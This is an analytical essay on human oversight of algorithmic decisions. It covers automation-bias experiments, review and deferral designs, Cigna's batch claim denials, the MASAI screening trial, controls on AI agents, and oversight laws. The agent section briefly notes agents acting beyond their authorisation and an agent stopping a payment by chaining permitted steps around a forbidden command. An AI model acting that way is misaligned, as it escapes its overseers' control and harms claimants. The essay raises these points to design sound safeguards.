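In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify targets in a hypothetical military task. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

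The general public does not choose military targets, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely, and they were less prone to bias.

The cadets' education may explain this, since all of them learn about military technology and how to work with AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public sample came from a nine-country survey two years earlier, when people had less experience with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. Defense One (2026) quotes Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as saying the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right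 now". A survey of about 12 minutes is also little evidence of how an officer would treat a system's recommendations after using it every night for six months.

### Improving the review step

The benefits office could change several things about the caseworker's job, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

It could hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, reports earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. Reducing over-reliance may not reduce errors, because a caseworker who has committed herself may catch more bad recommendations but also cling to her own mistakes, which would raise both c and o. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each patient without the AI before seeing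 its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis, although they were not testing it as a remedy. Deciding first also requires the caseworker to read every file properly, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

Explanations are a more popular remedy, but their results are more mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies with explanations may differ in other ways. *Trusting the Tool* gives a plausible reason for the conflict. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. If the software highlights a wage payment and the name on the account, the caseworker can see in seconds that the account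 belongs to the claimant's brother. A fluent paragraph about "a pattern consistent with undeclared earnings" gives her nothing to check. Language models produce such paragraphs easily, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that their fluency makes advice seem more credible.

The office could also add invented files with wrong recommendations and tell the caseworker afterwards which ones she missed. Airport security staff already work this way, with software that adds pictures of fake weapons to scans of real bags. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports the idea indirectly, but it does not establish that a few planted errors would keep caseworkers alert for years.

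Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If the office plants 100 and she catches 40, it can estimate c at 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The estimate applies only to the kinds of error managers thought to plant, which may be easier to spot than errors nobody expected. To estimate o, the office would still have to recheck recommendations she rejected.

The West Point comparison offers limited support for training. The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none, so a half-day introduction to the software could increase the caseworkers' trust without improving their judgment. Training on the system's known mistakes, such as those in the files of self-employed people, would give them specific errors to look for.

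Less research has examined the burden that rejecting a recommendation places on the reviewer. Investigating every disagreement between a referee and the AI, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings, is a good way to find faults in the system, but a tired referee may agree with the AI to avoid an investigation. The state agency could remove that incentive by checking a random sample of agreements just as closely.

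The effect of feedback is similarly hard to judge. Dell'Acqua told recruiters whether they were right on the first 12 applications and then stopped. He states in his summary that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but the AI's measured benefit was almost the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications that followed. Caseworkers in the benefits office get no feedback at all, and sending them the results of appeals would be cheap. That feedback alone would be one-sided, because appeals can reveal wrongful stops but not missed fraud.

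Reviewers also need a reason to do the job well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Many rechecked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops did not measure whether this approach caught more errors. The researchers build on an account of effective oversight that requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own behaviour, and the motivation to do the job properly. A caseworker who believes her review is a formality lacks that motivation, even if she meets the other three conditions.

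### Sending people only some of the cases

All these remedies keep the caseworker reading every flagged file. The alternative is to send her only the files she is likely to judge better than the software. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, because the system learns from past cases when to hand a decision to a person.

For each file, the system uses the office's weights for different errors to estimate the expected cost of a decision by the software and of one by the caseworker. It sends her the file if her expected cost, plus the cost of her time, is lower than the software's.

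Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 flagged files belong to employees and 1,000 to self-employed people. The software is wrong about 3% of the employees and 23% of the self-employed, which gives the same 500 errors as before. Without the recommendation, the caseworker is wrong about 10% of each group.

| Who decides | Errors among employees | Errors among the self-employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides all | 270 | 230 | 500 |
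| Caseworker decides all | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Software decides employees, caseworker decides self-employed | 270 | 100 | 370 |

Dividing the files between the caseworker and the software produces fewer errors than either would make alone, even though the caseworker is less accurate than the software on average. She also reads 1,000 files instead of 10,000.

The radiology experiment supports the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues used its data to calculate the best way to handle each case, given how the radiologists had actually performed. They found that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. They add that many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI's estimate if radiologists learned to combine it correctly with their own judgment. They did not test this way of assigning cases in a clinic.

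The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could be anything from a clear loss to a large gain. In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis for future experiments. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar want radiology to divide work this way. Rajpurkar is one of Agarwal's co-authors, so his support is not independent confirmation.

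Deferral works only if the system can identify the files it handles badly. Software that confused the claimant's bank account with his brother's may report high confidence that he has a salary, in which case it would not send the file to a person. The office also needs to know how well its caseworkers judge different kinds of file without help, which it cannot learn from records of people clicking "approve". Staff who see only unusual files may forget what an ordinary one looks like.

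Dividing the work this way also changes who has authority over a claimant's income. The caseworker previously approved most of 10,000 cases with very little influence over the result, and would now decide 1,000 with real influence. The other 9,000 people would lose their payments without anyone considering their files, about 270 of them wrongly. The office would have to stop telling the public that a person decides every case. It could let any claimant ask for a caseworker before the payment stops, but the people most likely to ask may not be the ones whose files are wrong.

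## When there are more decisions than people can review

Even a caseworker with excellent judgment can only protect the claimants whose files she has time to read. Suppose a proper review at the benefits office takes 20 minutes, long enough to open the bank records, check the name on each account and read any letters. Reviewing the software's 10,000 monthly recommendations would then take about 3,333 hours. The office's four reviewers can each spend 120 hours a month on this, or 480 hours in total. If they divided that time equally between the files, each file would get just under 3 minutes.

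The office could hire more reviewers, shorten each review, or fully review only some of the files. The table compares these choices using the earlier figures, in which 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong and 230 of those errors are among 1,000 self-employed claimants. It assumes that a full review catches 80% of the errors in the files it covers, that a 3-minute review catches 20%, and that the office stops the payments it does not review. The catch rates are invented.

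| Choice | What reviewers do | Wrongful stops prevented | Did a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 24 more reviewers | Read all 10,000 files for 20 minutes each | 400 | Yes, in every case |
| Shorten the review | Read all 10,000 files for under 3 minutes each | 100 | A person approved every stop, but often had no real chance to reach a different result |
| Review a random sample | Read 1,440 files for 20 minutes each | 58 | Yes, for about one claimant in seven |
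| Review by risk | Read the riskiest 1,000 files and 440 of the rest for 20 minutes each | 195 | Yes, for the same number of claimants, most of them self-employed |

Hiring protects the most people and is the only choice that makes the office's public statement fully true. Compared with review by risk, it takes about 14 extra hours of work for each additional wrongful stop it prevents. Someone who would otherwise lose their rent money may think those hours are worthwhile, even if a manager finds them too expensive.

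Shortening the review works better here than checking a random sample, because even a glance at every file catches some obvious mistakes. It would prevent more wrongful stops than the sample as long as it caught more than about 12% of the errors. However, 3 minutes is only an average. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 doubtful files, they would have 59 seconds for each of the others. A proper investigation takes as long as about seven average reviews, which gives reviewers another reason to approve, besides automation bias.

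The office could also leave unreviewed payments running until someone reached them. No claimant would lose money without a person's approval, but the queue would grow by 8,560 files a month. Or it could raise the threshold until the software flagged only 1,440 files a month. A person would then review every recommendation properly, but staffing levels would determine how much fraud the office tolerated, whatever weights its managers had chosen.

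### Choosing which files to review

To choose which files to review, the office needs to know how likely each recommendation is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, rather than which files have the highest fraud scores. Suppose one claimant has savings and a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, while another has no savings and a 9% chance. If wrongly stopping payments would do three times as much harm to the second claimant, her file has 13.5 times the expected harm (9 × 3, compared with 2 × 1). The reviewer should check her file, even though the software is more confident that the other claimant committed fraud.

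A ranking like this can miss errors that nobody expects, especially if it relies on the software's own confidence. Reviewers check 440 of the remaining 9,000 files to find such errors, so the office has to pick those files at random. If reviewers found 13 wrong recommendations, the estimated error rate would be about 3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5%, or roughly 150 to 450 people. Even if they found none, there could be about 60 wrongful stops among the 9,000.

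Reviewing a sample does little directly for the claimants outside it, about 257 of whom would wrongly lose their payments in this example. The office can help some of them if it reviews the sample before any payments stop and looks for the causes of the errors. If several of the 13 mistakes involved tenants whom one landlord had evicted, staff could search the unreviewed files for the same address. The office could also decide beforehand to suspend all the unreviewed stops if the sample contains more than 22 errors, and name the manager who must give that order. Without such a rule, a manager with a savings target might find a reason to let the stops go ahead.

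Review by risk also gives claimants unequal chances of a full review. Every self-employed person gets one, while a wrongly flagged employee has about a 5% chance. Reviewing a random sample is fairer in that respect, but it prevents fewer than a third as many wrongful stops. The inequality is easier to justify if any claimant can get a review on request, though the office would then have to reserve some of its 480 hours for those requests.

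In either case, the office has to change what it tells the public. It could truthfully write "a caseworker reviewed your file" to only 1,440 people. It should tell the other 8,560 that software made the recommendation, that nobody checked it, and how to get someone to check it.

### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, found a way for a few doctors to reject a very large number of claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the practice in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna employs doctors called medical directors to do these reviews.

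Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed the illnesses for which it would pay for particular tests and procedures. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without ever opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

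According to the documents, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas giving each claim 20 minutes would have taken 100,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

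Cigna had not carefully reviewed all these claims before. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to examine it. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The shortage of reviewers had worked in patients' favour as long as Cigna paid the claims that nobody examined, but PxDx made denial the default.

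One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, though the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence of how many denials were wrong.

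Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It also disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, a former executive whose team developed PxDx, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases, but that Cigna had a right to deny them. He may be right about many of the claims, since the documents do not show how many of the 300,000 denials were mistaken. But even if the list applied Cigna's rules accurately, that would not mean a doctor had considered each patient.

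Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

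At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because they did not contradict Cigna's evidence that the system had not handled their claims. Under the ruling, Cigna may have wronged the other three by not having a doctor decide their claims, even if a doctor would also have refused to pay.

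In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters less than what the doctors did. A doctor might need only a few seconds to confirm that a code is missing from a list, but she would need more time and information to notice that a particular patient should be an exception.

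The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, with two of the original patients remaining. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to give the patients' lawyers until 29 October to argue that the case should also cover other policyholders. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

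### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more careful way of allocating doctors' time in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in the country's screening programme. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this process or one supported by AI.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. A radiologist read each mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10.

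Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If that figure counts readings, the average fell from two per woman to about 1.1. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results on accuracy. The detection rates below come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

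| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because radiologists who spend less time reading mammograms might miss more of them. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was acceptably close to the standard process, meaning that it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support therefore passed the test, but the trial did not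 establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the count of 82 in the AI group against 93 in the standard group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is stronger, but it took time to build up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, the difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

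Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. With AI support, that is 6.4 divided by 7.95, or 80.5%. Sensitivity can therefore rise when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Here screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

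The trial supports moving human attention according to risk, but it does not isolate the effect of doing so. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks, which may account for much of the extra detection. The benefits office would also go further than the Swedish programme by leaving 8,560 people with no reader. For most women, the programme replaced the second reader but kept the first.

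A risk score can also direct attention away from the cases where people most need help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammogram-reading system on past screening data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some may not have been visible yet, so a second reader would not necessarily have found them.

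The MASAI researchers could measure interval cancers because they followed women with low scores as well as those with high ones. The benefits office would similarly have to trace a random sample of people whose payments it had stopped without review, including those who never appealed. The comparison between software versions also gives the office a reason to repeat this after each update, since an update can change which files people review.

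### When an agent takes hundreds of steps

AI agents make the shortage of reviewers worse, because they take many steps by themselves, any of which might affect someone. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to read claimants' letters, look up their files, ask for missing documents, update their records and draft replies. The agent takes 600 steps a day, and its supervisor has half an hour to check them. If she had to approve every step, she would have 3 seconds for each.

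A permission prompt pauses an agent until the user approves or refuses its next step, which keeps a human in the loop. Many agents also let the user approve all later steps of the same kind, which takes her out of the loop for those steps. The supervisor might do this on the first morning to avoid 200 questions about opening letters, and that would usually be sensible. Approving every "update a record" step would be less sensible if the category covered both correcting a spelling mistake and changing the bank account that receives a claimant's money.

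The wording of a prompt affects whether she can judge it. She can judge very little from "Run update on table 14?", but from "Send Mr Ali's payments to a different bank account, because of a letter received today?" she can see what will happen and what to check. She also needs a link to the letter, in case the agent misread it.

The share of prompts that users approve is as poor a measure of oversight as the number of recommendations a caseworker rejects, so the office would again have to plant some errors or recheck a sample. A user who switches off the prompts can still supervise the agent by following its work and interrupting when it goes wrong. She may catch more mistakes than someone who answers 600 questions, but nobody is supervising the agent if she leaves while it runs.

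The supervisor can use her half hour better if the office sorts the steps by consequence. Suppose 540 of the 600 steps only involve reading and drafting, 50 make changes that staff can easily undo, and 10 are hard to undo. She could spend two minutes on each of the 10 that are hard to undo and one minute on each of 10 chosen at random from the 50. This is the same approach as reviewing the riskiest benefits files and sampling the rest, and it depends just as much on somebody having sorted the steps correctly.

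Limits set in advance reduce the number of steps that need a person's attention. The office could let the agent read files and draft letters but give it no access to the command that stops a payment. It could restrict the agent to claimants whose letters arrived that day, or cap the number of records it may change in an hour. These limits work even while the supervisor is asleep, provided the payment software enforces them. In 2026, AI agents took actions beyond what anyone had authorised, so an office should not rely on a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions.

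Limits can fail when permitted steps combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The letters agent may be barred from stopping a payment but allowed to mark an address as invalid. If the payment software automatically suspends anyone without a valid address, the agent can cut off a claimant's income without using the forbidden command. The office therefore needs to test what the agent's permitted actions can trigger in other systems, as well as read the list of permissions.

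Checkpoints are planned pauses before steps that are hard to undo. They let the agent do the preparation freely and save the person's time for the moment when her answer matters most. When choosing where to put them, the office has to consider the effect on the claimant as well as on its own records. Stopping a payment may deserve a checkpoint even if it looks reversible on the supervisor's screen. Restarting the payment takes one click, but that does not restore a tenancy the claimant lost because his rent was late.

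A checkpoint can turn into a Cigna-style batch if the agent saves up 300 actions and submits them for one signature. The supervisor could reasonably sign once for 300 identical reminder letters after checking the wording and the list of recipients, but not for 300 decisions to stop a payment, because the facts about each claimant differ. The office could make the agent present those decisions separately, with the evidence for each, and limit the daily number to what she has time to read.

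Finally, someone needs the power to stop the agent while it is working. This puts a human on the loop, but it helps only if that person notices a problem in time. Suppose another agent has permission to stop payments, and it stops 10 a minute because of a faulty record. If the supervisor notices after half an hour, 300 people have already lost their payments. With a cap of 50 stops an hour, only 50 would have. A cap therefore makes a slow human reaction more likely to be useful, but it also slows the agent when it is right.

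Her stop button also has to work without the agent's cooperation. The simplest way is to cut off access to the payment software for the agent and any other agents it has started. The office must decide in advance what happens to unfinished work, because an agent that halts between stopping a payment and sending the letter leaves a claimant with no money and no explanation. Someone also has to go through the log, find the 50 people and pay them, and the office should include those hours when it works out how many staff it needs.

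## Laws that require a human decision-maker

The benefits office may not be free to decide how many files its staff review, because several governments already require a person to take part in certain decisions. Their rules differ in which decisions they cover and in whether the person must act before the decision or only after a complaint.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | When a person has to be involved |
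|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Usually afterwards, if someone asks |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act | High-risk uses, such as benefits, hiring and remote biometric identification | While the system is in use |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, if someone asks |
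| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions that a system makes or supports | Beforehand, if the likely impact is high |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Beforehand |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal at work | Beforehand, if the employer relies mainly on a system |

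### Article 22 and the word "solely"

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, for example by stopping their income.

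An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. The person must then have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would probably rely on a national law. If its software lawfully stopped a payment, the claimant could demand that a caseworker review the case, but might have no money until the review took place.

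The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records. The office would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a disability benefit would be harder to automate than an income supplement.

The easiest way to comply on paper is to have someone click "approve". The office can then argue that no decision is solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". A reader could take this to mean that any human intervention is enough to avoid Article 22.

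Joint guidelines from European data protection regulators, revised in 2018, are stricter. They bar organisations from avoiding Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take, so an office that allows three minutes per file could still claim to follow them.

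### When a score counts as the decision

A court case about a refused loan has made the click less useful as a defence. A lender turned down a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

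In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. SCHUFA, which had calculated OQ's score, argued that only the lender made a decision. The Court of Justice said this would leave a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

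The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has invoked their rights. The Court did not ban credit scores, but left the German court to decide whether national law authorised them. The German court had serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of a score and not its creation.

At the benefits office, unlike in SCHUFA, the same organisation runs the software and makes the final decision. The reasoning in SCHUFA could still apply, because if caseworkers approve almost every recommendation, the score largely determines who loses their income. However, caseworkers who checked every file properly would also approve almost everything if the software were nearly always right. A court would therefore need to look at how caseworkers reached their decisions as well as how often they agreed with the software.

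Organisations could also try to avoid the ruling by making the score look less important. For example, a lender could add a second test, such as how long the applicant has been in their job, that rarely changed the result.

EU lawmakers may change Article 22. The European Commission proposed a new version in 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital laws. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi then welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the change. That draft was a negotiating text, so the final law could still differ.

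### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its oversight rules to high-risk uses, whether or not the decision is solely automated. These uses include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or take back benefits. The benefits office would therefore have duties under the Act even if a caseworker approved every decision to stop benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

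- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of these rules do not require a person to approve each decision. An office might comply if it let a system stop payments automatically while a trained supervisor watched. Under Article 26, the office, as deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

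The developer could comply on paper by adding an override button, a manual and a warning about automation bias. The office could send its four reviewers on a one-day course and record their names. The warning may do little, since over-reliance seems to come partly from how people divide their attention. A regulator could object that the oversight was not effective, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The word "support" may give claimants a stronger argument, because an office that gives its staff 480 hours to read 10,000 files has arguably failed to support them, however good the training was.

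The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 40%. Even people who work separately may make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

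The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could remove the protection where people most need it.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to high-risk uses such as benefits decisions and biometric identification, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May on new fixed dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

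### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which is what the benefits software does.

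The new wording makes it harder to count a click of approval as human involvement. But the Act also makes automation easier, because an organisation can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A UK office whose caseworkers failed the test would not necessarily have broken the law, but it would owe claimants these safeguards. It would break the law if it withheld them because it believed its caseworkers' approvals were enough.

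The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says that "human input needs to be meaningful". Wilson and colleagues say that researchers and suppliers rarely make clear how to achieve this. The ICO's guidance on AI gives some detail. It says reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh factors beyond the system's output.

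An office could meet these expectations on paper with a job description that gives caseworkers the required powers. Better evidence would be the share of errors planted as a test that caseworkers catch, and what happened to those who rejected the most recommendations. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. These could make the legal test clearer, but a government that wanted to speed up its own decisions could also use them to make the test easier to pass.

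### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets requirements according to how much harm a decision could do. It covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace the official, so a department cannot avoid the requirements by adding a human approver. The directive is a government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and it binds federal departments but not companies or provinces.

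Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact on people | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide by itself |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide by itself |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People must take part during the process and make the final decision |
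| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | People must take part during the process and make the final decision |

This approach puts scarce human attention where mistakes do the most harm. Its weakness is that the department scores its own system. If the department were assessing software that stops an income supplement, for example, officials could disagree about whether the effect is reversible, because restarting the payments would not restore a tenancy the recipient had lost. Their answers could decide whether the system falls at level II or level III, and so whether a person has to make the final decision.

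A department can also lower its score by promising precautions. If its answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire takes 15% off the impact score. A system with a score of 55% would drop from level III, which starts just above 50%, to level II. A discount is reasonable in principle because some precautions reduce harm, but a department could avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker by promising consultation and record-keeping, neither of which would help a claimant whose unusual circumstances the software had missed.

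Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can dispute the answers. Disputing them would be easier if departments had to describe the worst plausible outcome for one person, as well as tick a box for the typical outcome.

### Doctors and health insurers in California

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and state laws mostly cover particular kinds of decision. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) applies when a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software to help judge whether care is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary.

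The bill is more specific than the European rules about what that person has to do. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances, as well as their medical history where it applies. The insurer must explain its clinical reasons to the patient. Its letter to the treating doctor must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial, so a doctor who disagrees can speak to the person who was required to review the case.

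The requirement for a competent professional is older than SB 1120, and similar rules in other states did not stop Cigna's medical directors from signing denials in batches. The bill adds limits on the software and lets regulators inspect it. It also covers reviews after treatment, so an insurer in Cigna's position could not avoid the rule because the patient had already received care.

The bill still leaves some room for insurers to comply only on paper. It sets maximum times for a decision, usually five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for a review. An insurer could give a physician access to every record and a target of 300 cases an hour. That would leave 12 seconds per case, hardly enough to consider a patient's history, but regulators would need the insurer's computer logs to prove how long the physician spent. An insurer might also avoid this part of the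 law by describing a refusal as a matter of policy coverage rather than medical necessity.

The restriction on software applies to denials, delays and changes, not to approvals. This makes sense if wrongly refusing care is worse than wrongly paying for it, and it saves physicians' time for patients who might lose something. The benefits office could similarly let software continue payments but never stop them.

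### Firing decisions in California

Another California law, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Employers that rely "primarily" on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

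The last rule is unusually strong because a reviewer who finds a problem does more than give advice. She may corroborate the output with personnel files, interviews or the employee's work, but the rule's weakness is that she may also use the data that produced the output.

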